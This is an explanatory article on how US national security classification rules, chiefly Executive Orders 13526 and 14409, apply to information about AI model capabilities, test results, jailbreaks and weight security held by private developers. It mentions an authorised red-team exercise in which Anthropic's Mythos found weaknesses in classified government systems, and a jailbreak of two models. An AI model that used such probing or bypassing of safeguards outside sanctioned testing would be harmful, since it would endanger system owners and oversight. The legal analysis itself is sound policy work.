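# Classification of Information about AI Capabilities and Vulnerabilities under National Security Secrecy Rules

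## What classification is and what AI information is at issue

Classification is the procedure a government uses to make information secret because its release would damage national security. In the United States, an authorised official marks the information Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. Only people who have been cleared by the government and need the information for their work may then see it. The practice developed to protect information about forts, weapons and codes. In June 2026, President Donald Trump applied it to a part of artificial intelligence through Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which directs agencies to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can attack computer systems.

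A test that became public the same month illustrates the difficulties. US intelligence agencies and the AI company Anthropic had used the company's Mythos model to probe highly sensitive government computer systems. Senator Mark Warner said at a Senate hearing on 11 June that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed the claim to the head of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and the security of classified networks. An unnamed official later told the Associated Press that Mythos had identified certain weaknesses within hours but had not necessarily exploited them in that time, according to KIRO 7's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026)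 added that this was a red-team exercise, meaning a trial attack that a system's owner arranges, not an outside breach. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

For the government's own records, an official with written authority to classify decides who may be told of such a result. That official acts under Executive Order 13526 (2009), the presidential order that sets the US classification rules, and must find that four conditions are met, including that the government owns, produced or controls the information. What Anthropic knows about Mythos from its own work is a separate matter, and much of the law in this area depends on that difference.

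### What a marking does

The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* (2010) quotes the federal law that defines classified information as material "designated and clearly marked or clearly represented", under a statute or an executive order, as needing protection for reasons of national security. So information, however dangerous, is normally not classified until an official designates it. The exception is Restricted Data, nuclear information that the Atomic Energy Act makes secret from the moment it exists.

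The marking shows the level, the official and agency responsible, a date or event at which secrecy ends, and a short reason for the classification. The level depends on the harm the official expects from a leak: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. The originating agency must also mark which portions of a document are classified and which are not, so a long report on an AI model may have only one paragraph marked Secret.

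Classification places lasting restrictions on the people who handle a document. To read it, a person needs both a clearance and a specific "need to know", as the Butler Eagle explains. Anyone who copies or summarises the classified part must carry its marking into the new text. Under Executive Order 13526, an unauthorised disclosure does not automatically declassify information, so an official who reads a classified test result in the newspaper is still not free to confirm it. According to the Butler Eagle, officials reported applying one of the three markings more than 49 million times in 2017.

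### The presidential orders from 1940 to 2009

The armed forces had their own secrecy rules from 1869. President Franklin Roosevelt signed the first presidential order on classification in March 1940, relying on a 1938 statute about military installations and equipment. Kosar (2009), in *Security Classification Policy and Procedure*, found nothing in that statute's history to suggest that Congress expected it to lead to a classification system. *Classification Under Executive Orders* dates the Top Secret level to 1944, when the Office of War Information aligned American practice with an agreement with Britain.

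In 1951, Harry Truman extended the classification system in peacetime from the military to every executive agency and replaced "national defense" as the ground for secrecy with the looser "national security". Congress and the press worried about what civilian agencies would hide. Dwight Eisenhower responded to the criticism in 1953 by restoring "national defense", abolishing the lowest level (Restricted), which left the three levels still in use, and taking the power to classify away from 28 government bodies.

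Later presidents mostly argued over what could be secret and for how long. In 1972 Richard Nixon forbade officials to classify information to hide inefficiency or avoid embarrassment. In 1978 Jimmy Carter also forbade classification to hide violations of law, and he ruled out classifying basic scientific research with no clear relation to national security. He was also the first to list the subjects that classified information had to concern. Ronald Reagan lengthened the list in 1982, adding, among other things, the "vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems, installations, projects, or plans" that relate to national security. George W. Bush added infrastructures and protection services to that item in 2003. The present order keeps this wording, which is the part of the order that most closely fits an AI test result.

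Presidents also repeatedly changed the rule for doubtful cases. Carter told officials to choose the less restrictive course. Reagan told them to protect the information as if it were classified until an authorised official had decided. Bill Clinton's 1995 order reversed this by telling officials not to classify information if there was significant doubt, and Bush removed Clinton's rule. Barack Obama restored it in Executive Order 13526 of December 2009 and added that no information may remain classified indefinitely.

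Each of these reversals needed only a president's signature, because the classification system rests mostly on presidential orders. Congress has also passed related laws. According to the Congressional Research Service, statutes punish disclosing defence information, codes and cryptography, and the names of covert agents, and a law for the 1995 fiscal year made the president responsible for the procedures on access. The Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to request government records, exempts properly classified records. An executive order on its own is weaker than a statute. It cannot contradict an act of Congress, and it generally binds only executive agencies. Breaching it leads to a reprimand or the loss of a job, as *Classification Under Executive Orders* points out, but prosecution requires a statute. The limit to agencies matters a good deal for AI, because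 private companies build the most capable models with their own staff and money.

Executive Order 13526, issued by President Obama, remains in force. In August 2026, the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that supervises the classification system, described the order as defining the classification rules in *Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for Declassification Decisions* (2026). In late September, ISOO was still issuing notices on how to safeguard classified material, and its list of notices runs to 4 November (ISOO, 2026).

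### Secrecy that is not classification

Much government information is protected without being classified. Controlled unclassified information is material that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires agencies to safeguard, such as personal records. A separate order, Executive Order 13556, governs it, and ISOO (2026) issued new guidance under that order in September. Readers need no security clearance, but they must follow handling rules. According to Department of Defense training material for 2026, staff must encrypt such information in e-mail and process it only on equipment the government has supplied or approved.

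Other government information is unclassified but unpublished. Executive Order 14409 called for both the classified benchmarking process and a voluntary framework by August 2026. Under the framework, companies let the government examine new models before release. The benchmark and the threshold that a model must reach are classified. The framework is unclassified, but the White House withheld it too. An official told reporters that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", The Next Web reported. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details, and the order does not require the government to publish them. An outsider who obtained a copy of the framework could read it without a clearance, but reading the threshold would require both a clearance and a need to know.

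The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a similar case. It tests the most capable models under voluntary agreements with their developers. In June 2026 the administration reportedly told it to stop issuing public reports on what leading models can do, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*. Such an instruction keeps the reports from the public but does not classify them.

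Companies protect their own secrets through trade secret law and nondisclosure agreements. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because competitors do not know it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The owner can sue someone who steals it, but not a rival who works it out independently. A nondisclosure agreement is a contract that binds the people who sign it. Both can restrain the government as well as private parties. Under Executive Order 14409, for example, officials get early access to a model subject to confidentiality, intellectual-property and nondisclosure terms.

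Companies often choose to withhold information. Anthropic publicly named only 12 of the organisations to which it had given Mythos, and a source said the NSA was among the unnamed ones, according to Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Anthropic could have released the other names at any time, a choice that an official who knew them from a classified document would not have had.

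Cases in which a company agrees to a government request are the hardest to place within the classification system. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that, from the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and CAISI that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption. The administration asked them to pause the work, and the matter stayed private for months. VandeHei describes private conversations and a request but mentions no classification order, and it is unclear whether every company complied. He also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and he likens the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". If that description is right, the regime operates largely without the markings, deadlines and written reasons that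 Executive Order 13526 requires.

### The kinds of AI information

The AI models at issue here are programs whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts during training on large amounts of text and other data. Developers do not program a model's abilities directly, so they have to test it to find out what it can do. These tests are called capability evaluations. Frontier models, which are among the most capable when they are released, attract the most attention.

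Evaluation scores show how often a model completed a task and how hard the task was. In June 2026 Irregular, a testing company that works with AI developers and governments, released a benchmark that covers several steps of a cyberattack. These include running commands on someone else's machine, gaining higher privileges there and reaching a restricted network (Axios, *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, 2026). The skill being measured is therefore not secret in itself, but a score on the government's own test can be, since an adversary may learn from it which model is worth stealing or which defences will fail.

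Test items are the individual problems, and a threshold is the score that triggers a consequence, such as a government review. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that detailed offensive tests could give attackers a roadmap for improving their own systems. Discretion also helps keep the problems out of training data, because if a model has trained on them, a high score may reflect memory more than skill. But outsiders who cannot see the test cannot judge whether officials apply it consistently, a drawback that the article weighs against the benefit. Tests also become outdated quickly. Axios quotes a warning from Stanford's 2026 AI Index that evaluations meant to stay hard for years "are saturated in months", meaning that the best models soon score near the maximum.

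Elicitation methods draw out abilities that a model does not show in ordinary use. A tester may reword the request, supply the model with software tools, let it make many attempts or train it further on examples of the task. An evaluation that omits these methods can badly understate the danger, but using them also produces something close to instructions for misuse.

A "vulnerability" may be a weakness in the model, in the company that holds it, or in other software that the model has examined. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters around them, and a jailbreak is a way of getting past these safeguards. According to *Anthropic's Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours* (Paganini, 2026), the administration ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to keep foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after someone had discovered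 a jailbreak. Anthropic complied by switching both models off for all customers, though it did not think the problem justified the order. The details of a jailbreak help the developer repair the safeguards, but they also help anyone else get past them until the repair is done.

Information about the security of model weights concerns the company that holds them, and includes the layout of a data centre, the list of staff with access and the results of trial break-ins. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards or supervision. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 directs agencies to guard frontier models and their data centres from foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*). Agencies that help with this work will learn where the weak points are.

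Mythos found flaws in other software running on the government's systems. Here the model is the tool, and the weakness belongs to whoever runs or sells the software. Executive Order 14409 also sets up a clearinghouse where agencies and companies are to find, confirm and repair such flaws together, which requires telling a fair number of people about them.

Research methods, finally, include both knowledge of how to build more capable models and discoveries that the models themselves produce. Examples are training techniques, model design, the choice of data and mathematical results such as the recent ones on encryption. Most of this information originates in private companies, but it does not always stay there. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that developers that join the voluntary reviews may face probing questions about architecture,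 training data and the results of trial attacks. Their answers would put sensitive details in federal systems that foreign spies have strong reason to attack.

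## When information held by a private AI company can be classified

Original classification is the first decision that a piece of information must be secret. Section 1.1(a) of Executive Order 13526 allows it only if all of these conditions hold:

1. An official with original classification authority makes the decision.
2. The US government owns the information, produced it, had someone produce it, or controls it.
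3. The information falls within one of the subject categories that the order lists.
4. The official determines that an unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

The subject categories and the damage test concern the content of the information. For a private AI company, the questions of who decides whether to classify the information and what stake the government has in it usually come up earlier. If a company uses its own staff and money to discover that its model can do something very dangerous, an official generally has no power under the order to classify the discovery, however great the danger.

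The order's definitions contain the same limit. Section 6.1 defines "information" as knowledge or documents that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. On a strict reading, what a company learns on its own is not "information" under the order, so the order's rules on marking and handling do not apply to it.

### Who can make the decision

An original classification authority is a person with written authorisation from the president, the vice president, an agency head or another official whom the president has designated. Nobody at an AI company can hold this power, because the Code of Federal Regulations' *Classification*, a rule for firms that do classified work, lets only government officials make original classification decisions. A company's staff may apply markings only to carry over a decision that an official has already made.

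The Federal Register's *Original Classification Authority* (2010) lists the officials whom President Obama designated when he signed the order. Several of them now have a role in the government's AI work, as do two officials who are not on the list. Most of that work is under Executive Order 14409 and a related memorandum that the Congressional Research Service summarises.

| Official | Highest level on the 2009 list | Part in AI work |
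|---|---|---|
| Secretary of Defense | Top Secret | Department helps to develop the classified benchmark |
| Secretary of Homeland Security | Top Secret | Oversees the civilian cybersecurity agency, which also works on the benchmark |
| Secretary of the Treasury | Top Secret | Department leads the clearinghouse for AI-related software flaws |
| Secretary of Energy | Top Secret | Works with companies on the security of data centres and models |
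| Director of National Intelligence | Top Secret | Works with companies on the security of data centres and models |
| Director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy | Top Secret | Reportedly invited to help manage CAISI |
| Secretary of Commerce | Secret | Oversees CAISI |
| Director of the NSA | Not listed | Agency leads work on the classified benchmark |
| National Cyber Director | Not listed | Helps to develop the classified benchmark |

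An official who can classify at one level can also classify at lower levels. Agency heads may delegate this power to subordinates, but they must do so in writing, identify each person by name or position, and delegate to no more people than necessary. The director of the NSA therefore depends on a delegation, which the Secretary of Defense can give because the NSA is part of the Department of Defense. The National Cyber Director, whose office Congress created only in 2021, would need a delegation or a later designation. Everyone with this power must take training each year, including on how to avoid classifying too much. Anyone who misses the training without a waiver loses the power until they complete it.

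CAISI is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Secretary of Commerce can classify a CAISI test result as Confidential or Secret and can delegate that power to an official at the centre. Under the 2009 list, nobody at the department can make the original decision to classify a result as Top Secret. If CAISI's staff thought a result should be Top Secret, an official outside the department, such as the Secretary of Energy, would have to decide.

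In late September 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). CAISI is now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and report to the National Cyber Director and to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried a November report that staff were already reporting there informally, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. Kratsios's office can classify information as Top Secret, so the move would bring the centre's leaders closer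 to someone with that authority but would not give it to them.

### What counts as government control

The order's second condition requires that the information is "owned by, produced by or for, or is under the control ..." the government. Ownership and production are fairly plain terms, but control is harder to interpret, and section 6.1 does not define it, though it defines 47 other terms.

The directive that implements the order defines control, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Reporting and Definitions*, as the authority of "the agency that originates information", or of whichever agency takes over its functions, "to regulate access to the information". Control is therefore a legal power, and having a copy is not enough. The definition also assumes that an agency originated the information. If a company writes a report and e-mails it to the NSA, the NSA can decide which of its own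 employees may open the file, but receiving the report gives it no authority over the copy on the company's computers or over what the company's engineers remember.

The Central Intelligence Agency has its own definition of control for handling requests for its records. Under *Definitions* in the Code of Federal Regulations, control means that the agency owns the records, or that a federal statute or legal privilege allows it to regulate access to them. This definition does not mention who originated the records, but it also requires a legal basis beyond possession.

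The control that satisfies the second condition must exist before an agency decides to classify a document, and it must come from something other than classification, such as a contract, a purchase or the agency's own work. Classifying a document gives the agency power over who may see it, but if that power counted as control, every decision to classify would satisfy the condition.

### How AI information comes within the order

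Information about a private company's model most simply meets the second condition for classification when the government tests the model itself. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (5 May 2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers frequently gave CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed, and evaluators from other agencies could take part. The government produces the scores, logs and reports from such tests, so they meet the condition even though a company built the model. Testing alone does not make the model's weights government information.

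Some of the centre's results are public. The centre's current web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, lists a published assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Anyone can download the model's weights. The page also describes the centre's job as leading "unclassified evaluations" of abilities that may threaten national security.

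Work that a company does itself can be classified if it is done under a government contract, because the company then produces the information for the government. Suppose the Defense Department pays a developer to measure how well its model finds flaws in military software. The department must specify in writing which elements of the work are classified, and the developer must follow that specification. When the contract ends, the developer returns what it received and hands over what it owes the government under the contract. Unless the department objects, the developer may keep copies of government material for two years, during which the specification stays in force. A research agreement could have a similar effect if it required the company to produce test results for the agency. An agreement that only lets government testers use a model would not turn the company's own tests into government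 work.

An agency may also give a company classified test items, such as a set of hacking problems, to run on the company's own machines. The company needs cleared staff and approved facilities. If its report repeats or paraphrases the problems, its employees must carry the classification marking over to the report. The classified content was the government's before the company saw it. Receiving the problems does not make the company's earlier tests classified, but it can complicate the status of related work done afterwards.

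Finally, a company may produce something that it thinks should be secret. Section 1.3(e) of the order covers an employee, contractor, licensee, certificate holder or grantee of an agency who has no authority to classify. That person must protect the information as if it were classified and promptly send it to an agency that has an interest in the subject and the power to classify it. The agency must decide within 30 days. For contractors, the Code of Federal Regulations adds a temporary label, "CLASSIFICATION DETERMINATION PENDING", with the level at which to protect the material until then. The company may also mark the material as proprietary, unless the material draws on government material or earlier deliverables.

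This procedure has two gaps for AI companies. Section 1.3(e) sets no penalty if an agency misses the deadline, and the order creates no rights that a company could enforce in court. The procedure also applies only to people with one of the listed ties to an agency, so a developer with no government contract, licence, certificate or grant has no duty under the order to submit anything. The order does not define "contractor", so it is less clear whether a company whose only tie is a voluntary testing agreement counts as one.

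Submitting information to the government does not make it eligible for classification. The submission instructions in the rule for contractors repeat that an official can classify information only if the government owns, produced or controls it.

### Information that a company shares voluntarily

Can an official classify information that a private developer already knew before telling the government? This question would arise if a developer discovered, in its own laboratory, a method for making its model much better at attacking power grids, and then voluntarily told an agency about it.

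The Department of Defense manual *DoD Information Security Program* (2012, last changed in January 2025) contains the most direct published answer, which covers independent research and development by contractors and individuals. If they did the work without past or current access to classified information associated with the specific result, the department may not classify the result unless the government first acquires a proprietary interest in it or the company asks the department to place it under the classification system. A company that makes this request keeps its ownership. If the company refuses to go through the clearance process and the government acquires no proprietary interest, the information "may not be classified".

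Under the manual, a developer who tells an agency about a discovery does not give the government control of the method, because telling the agency is neither a sale nor a request to classify it. The manual does require someone who believes that such information needs protection to safeguard it and submit it for a decision, but the same limits apply to that decision.

NASA has a similar rule for unsolicited proposals. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Proprietary information* (1979), NASA can classify a company's proposal that it agrees to support. If NASA rejects the proposal but thinks its contents would deserve classification "if it were under Government jurisdiction", it should explain why and identify an interested agency. It should also instruct the company to protect the proposal as though it were classified while that agency prepares an "advisory classification opinion". The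 wording treats a rejected proposal as outside the government's jurisdiction, which is why NASA offers advice instead of applying a classification marking.

The rule for contractors is stricter about information that a contractor develops outside a classified contract. To be classified, such information must involve a government stake and must also incorporate classified material to which the contractor had earlier access. Read literally, that would rule out some cases the Defense Department's manual allows, such as a discovery that the government buys from a company that has never seen anything classified. Under all of these texts, however, a company's independent discovery stays outside the classification system if the company has only described it to an official.

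The government's strongest argument is that an agency controls a developer's report once it receives it. The implementing directive defines federal records to include material that an agency has "received" in the course of public business, so the report may become a federal record when it arrives. This argument has some force for the agency's own copy, but it is much weaker for the company's files, because the directive gives control to the agency that originates the information. The Defense Department's manual would also have little purpose if receiving a report were enough to give an agency control.

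The manual's condition about access poses a more practical risk for AI companies. Developers that work closely with the NSA or the Defense Department may have cleared employees who have read classified reports on certain kinds of attack. If those employees then help develop a new method for the same kind of attack, the company may struggle to show that it worked without access to associated classified information. Losing this protection would not by itself make the method classifiable, since the government would still need to own, have produced or control it. A company that wants to preserve its independence would do well to keep dated records of what it knew before each briefing and to keep briefed staff out of the research.

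The government can in any case classify what it adds. If the NSA repeats the developer's experiment and finds that the method works against a particular military network, it can classify that finding because the government produced it. If the NSA then briefs the developer's cleared staff, they may not reveal the finding, although they may still discuss the original method. An engineer who knows both will have to be careful not to reveal the finding when discussing the method in public. The order's definition of "confidential sources" also includes organisations that give the government national security information in confidence. An agency might therefore classify the fact that a company had approached it, even if it could not classify the company's own research.

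These texts are limited as evidence, partly because none of them was written with AI models in mind. The manual applies to the Defense Department, including the NSA, but not to the Commerce or Energy Departments, and the NASA rule applies only to NASA. A few statutes, including the Atomic Energy Act, restrict private information even if the government does not control it.

### The agreements between CAISI and AI companies

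The outcome depends heavily on contracts, so the terms on which companies give CAISI their models matter. Five developers have publicly announced agreements. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*, the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI reached agreements in May 2026.

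*The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in June 2026 Meta was the only major US developer that had not signed an agreement with the centre. *We hope to sign the agreement soon* (Hale, 2026), published the same day, described government pressure on Meta to sign. The centre's current page does not name its partners, so the public list is drawn from announcements and may be out of date.

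NIST described the agreements in general terms. They allow testing before and after a model's release, joint research and information sharing, and they "support testing in classified environments". The announcement does not cover who owns the results, whether a company may publish them or stop CAISI from publishing them, or whether it must keep secret what CAISI tells it. The Congressional Research Service noted that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests. The White House finalised the framework for voluntary reviews in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), but it is unpublished, so outsiders cannot use it to answer these questions either.

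The missing terms matter to the second condition only for information that the company supplies. Results that CAISI produces already meet the condition because the government is their author. The case for government control of a developer's own test reports would be much stronger if a clause gave the Commerce Department a proprietary interest in them or let the department decide who could see them. A clause that only obliged officials to keep the company's secrets would weaken that case, because it would confirm that the company controls access.

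### Five examples

1. A developer tests its new model on hacking problems that its own staff wrote. The result is outside the order, because the company produced it for itself. The same is true if the company hires a private auditor, as leading developers agreed to do in a voluntary pact in September 2026. TechSpot reported that the companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and need not publish the findings.

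2. The developer sends that test report to CAISI without being asked. What the company knew remains outside the order, since it has neither sold the information nor requested classification. A memorandum in which CAISI's staff compare the report with their own tests is government information, and an official could classify the part that the government added.

3. CAISI tests an unreleased model on its own computers. The scores meet the second condition because the government produced them. They remain unclassified unless an official with authority decides otherwise, and the Secretary of Commerce can go no higher than Secret.

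4. The NSA gives cleared employees at a company a set of classified hacking problems, and they run the company's model on them. The problems stay classified on the company's premises, and so does any passage of the results that reveals them. If the company did the work under a contract, the results as a whole may also be information produced for the government. The company's earlier tests on its own problems are unaffected.

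5. The NSA uses a company's model to look for weaknesses in a classified network, much as agencies did with Anthropic's Mythos. The list of weaknesses is within the order, because the government ran the test and the list describes its own systems. An official with Secret or Top Secret authority can classify it, provided that the subject and the expected damage also qualify. The company may not publish the list if its cleared staff have seen it, but it may still publish what it had already learned about the model from its own research.

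## The subject categories, the damage test and the limits on classifying

Even when the government owns, produces or controls a piece of AI information, an official can classify it only after finding that it concerns a subject on a fixed list and that its disclosure could be expected to damage national security. Executive Order 13526 also forbids classifying information for certain purposes, such as sparing an agency embarrassment. The outcome depends on the information's content, so the rules may allow classification of only one of two items from the same laboratory, such as a test score and a training technique.

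### The categories that can hold AI information

Section 1.4 of the order, as the White House published it, lists eight subjects, lettered (a) to (h). Four of them can readily include technical facts about AI:

- (c) intelligence activities, sources and methods, and cryptology, which is the making and breaking of codes
- (e) scientific, technological or economic matters relating to the national security
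- (g) the "vulnerabilities or capabilities" of systems, infrastructures and several similar things, again where they relate to the national security
- (h) the development, production or use of weapons of mass destruction

The remaining subjects are military plans and weapons, information from foreign governments, foreign relations, and programmes for safeguarding nuclear material. These subjects can also cover AI, for instance when the armed forces build a model into a weapon or an allied government shares a test result in confidence. The order presumes that leaking foreign government information causes damage, so an official who classifies the ally's result has less to prove.

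Intelligence methods would include the way NSA analysts use a model to sort intercepted messages, and an agency hacking technique that its staff had turned into a test problem. A mathematical result that weakens a cipher, like those that AI companies reported to the NSA in 2026, falls under cryptology.

The order uses the definition of weapons of mass destruction in the statute on foreign intelligence surveillance, which covers biological and chemical weapons. The 2003 version of category (h) read only "weapons of mass destruction". President Obama narrowed it to the development, production or use of these weapons, so a test of how well a model detects an outbreak would probably have to qualify under another category.

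Category (e) is very broad, since almost any advance in AI is a technological matter. Category (g) is the closest fit for test results. The order does not define "system", "vulnerability" or "capability", but a model running on a company's servers is a system in the ordinary sense. A single test can involve two systems, as when agencies used Mythos to probe government networks and the result described both a capability of the model and the weaknesses of the networks.

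### What "relating to the national security" leaves out

The order defines national security as "the national defense or foreign relations of the United States", which is narrower than public safety or the national interest. Fraud, invasions of privacy, lost jobs and harm to a chatbot's users do not in themselves concern defence or foreign relations. If a flaw in a company's AI assistant let one customer read another's invoices, an official could not classify it under category (g), even though it is a vulnerability of a system. The same flaw in an assistant that the army uses to plan its supplies could qualify.

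The phrase "relating to the national security" comes at the end of a long list in category (g), so someone might argue that it limits only the last item, "protection services". That reading would make little difference, because every category is subject to the damage test, and the order defines damage as harm to national defence or foreign relations.

Capabilities that affect private infrastructure are harder to place in a subject category. Using a model to shut down a regional power grid would mostly hurt households and businesses, but military bases use the grid too. The order does not state how closely information must relate to a category, and an official who wants to classify it can usually find some link to defence.

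### How the capability and vulnerability category changed

Ronald Reagan's order, *National Security Information* (1982), placed the category second on its list. In *An Overview of Executive Order 12356*, Schroeder (1982) traced that order's changes to experience in litigation and administration under Jimmy Carter's rules, and wrote that they were meant to strengthen the executive branch's ability to protect information. Bill Clinton's *Executive Order 12958* (Federal Register, 1995) moved the category to the end of the list and barely changed its wording. George W. Bush's amended text, *Executive Order 12958* (2003), widened the category.

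| Order | Whose vulnerabilities or capabilities it covered | What an official did if disclosure could be expected to cause damage | How long secrecy lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reagan, 1982 | Systems, installations, projects and plans | Had to classify | As long as national security required |
| Clinton, 1995 | Systems, installations, projects and plans | Could classify, if able to identify or describe the damage | 10 years, with exemptions and extensions |
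| Bush, 2003 | Also infrastructures and protection services, with a mention of transnational terrorism | Could classify, if able to identify or describe the damage | 10 years by default, up to 25 |
| Obama, 2009 | The same things as in 2003, without the mention of terrorism | Could classify, if able to identify or describe the damage | 10 years by default, up to 25 |

The rules around the category changed more than the category itself. Reagan's order required officials to classify information if they expected its disclosure to cause damage. Since 1995 the orders have permitted classification without requiring it. Reagan's list also ended with an open category, which let the president, agency heads and other authorised officials add subjects. Clinton removed it, and Kosar notes that any new category then needed a new executive order. This is still true, so an official who thinks AI should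 have its own category cannot create one.

Clinton's order let officials exempt some subjects, including cryptology and weapons of mass destruction, from the ten-year limit when they first classified the information. Capabilities and vulnerabilities were not among these subjects, so an official who wanted to keep such information secret for longer had to renew the classification for up to ten years at a time. Bush's order allowed officials to classify information in any category for up to 25 years from the start.

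The addition of "infrastructures" in 2003 matters most for AI because it makes findings about privately run power, water and communications networks easier to classify. These networks are among the most likely targets of a model that can attack computers. Obama took the reference to transnational terrorism out of the category but kept it in the damage test, so the change probably had little practical effect.

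### The damage test

To classify information, an official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosing it could cause. If CAISI finds that a model can disable the pumps at a water plant, the model is dangerous whether or not anybody learns of the test. That danger is a reason to restrict the model, but it does not by itself justify classifying the finding. The official has to explain what harm publication would add. For example, it might show a hostile government which type of pump to attack, or persuade that government that the model is worth stealing.

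Publication might also lead the plant's operators to repair the pumps, but the damage test does not require an official to weigh that benefit. The order mentions the public interest in disclosure only in its rules on declassification, and only for exceptional cases. But since classification is optional, an official who expects publication to do more good than harm may leave the finding unclassified.

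Under the implementing rule, in FindLaw's *Classification standards*, an official need not describe the damage in writing when deciding to classify information, but must be able to do so if somebody challenges the classification or demands access. The damage test is therefore weakest for information that few people know exists.

When officials assess damage, they are to consider the information's sensitivity, value, utility and provenance, meaning where it came from. Clinton's order listed only the first three. Provenance is relevant to AI because the same claim can be more credible from one source than from another. A foreign government may doubt a figure that a developer gives for its own model but believe the same figure in an NSA report.

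The classification level, from Confidential to Top Secret, rises with the expected damage, but the order gives no examples and does not define "serious" or "exceptionally grave". An official with significant doubt about whether to classify information must not classify it, and one with significant doubt about the level must choose the lower one. Kosar points out that Clinton's order, which contained both rules, did not explain "significant", and the present order does not either. Under the present order, the rule against classifying in doubtful cases creates no rights that a court could enforce.

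The meaning of an AI test result is often in doubt. A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability or because the testers prompted it poorly, and a high score may partly reflect problems that the model saw in training. An official who is unsure what a score means will struggle to describe the harm from revealing it, although doubt about a result is not quite the same as doubt about the need for secrecy.

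### Ten years, twenty-five years and the life of a frontier model

When classifying information, the official must choose a date or event that will end its secrecy, based on how long the information will remain sensitive. If the official cannot determine an earlier date or event, the period is ten years, or up to 25 if the sensitivity requires it. An official may later extend a shorter period to 25 years from the document's origin. Only two kinds of information can receive a longer period at the outset: information that would reveal a human intelligence source, and key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction.

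These periods are long for AI. A test result from June 2026 would stay secret until June 2036 under the default and could stay secret until 2051. The transformer, the design on which today's language models are built, was first published less than ten years before that test. A model stays at the frontier for only months, and Stanford's AI Index has warned that the tests stop being useful about as quickly. A score released under the default rule will describe a model that has been obsolete for most of the ten years.

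The order allows much shorter periods. An official could set secrecy to end after 12 months, when a company repairs a flaw, or when anyone can download a model with the same ability. The default applies only if the official cannot identify an earlier date or event, and there will usually be one for a model's score. The order also requires agencies to declassify information as soon as it no longer meets the standards for classification, though in practice someone has to notice this first.

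Some AI information stays sensitive for longer than the model it concerns. A model may be out of date in a year, while a flaw it found in a dam's control system may remain for twenty. Most historical records become public automatically after 25 years, but an agency head may still withhold "current vulnerabilities" of systems, installations or infrastructures if they relate to national security. There is no matching exemption for capabilities in general.

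### Forbidden purposes and basic science

Section 1.7(a) forbids officials to classify information in order to:

1. hide illegal acts, inefficiency or officials' mistakes
2. spare a person, an organisation or an agency embarrassment
3. restrain competition
4. hold back information that national security does not require anyone to protect

Earlier orders applied these prohibitions to the decision to classify. Obama's order extended them to keeping information classified and to failing to declassify it. An agency that had good reason to hide a flaw in 2026 is therefore not allowed to keep it secret in 2030 merely because it never fixed the flaw.

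The words "in order to" mean that these limits depend on the official's purpose. An official may classify a test that embarrasses the NSA if its release would also help an attacker, and may classify a technique even though this leaves one company with an advantage over its rivals. A challenger has to show that the official aimed to prevent embarrassment or limit competition, which is hard when the official's reasons are secret. The ban on classifying information to prevent embarrassment applies whether the secrecy would spare an AI company or an agency.

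These prohibitions apply only to classification. When the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on leading models, it did not classify the reports, so section 1.7(a) did not limit the decision, even if it was meant to avoid embarrassment.

Section 1.7(b) also bars officials from classifying basic scientific research information that is "not clearly related to the national security". Other scientific information needs only to relate to national security, but for basic research the relation must be clear. The order does not define basic research, and the term is hard to apply to AI. A study of why large networks learn at all is surely basic research, while a recipe for training a model to find software flaws is not. Much of the work in AI laboratories falls somewhere between the two, because a discovery that explains how models learn can also make the next model more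 capable.

### When the information is already public

The rule that a leak does not automatically declassify information used to be broader. Reagan's order applied it to "any unofficial publication", in the United States or abroad. The orders since 1995 mention only unauthorised disclosure, which means passing classified information to someone not authorised to receive it. A company that publishes its own independent finding is not making an unauthorised disclosure.

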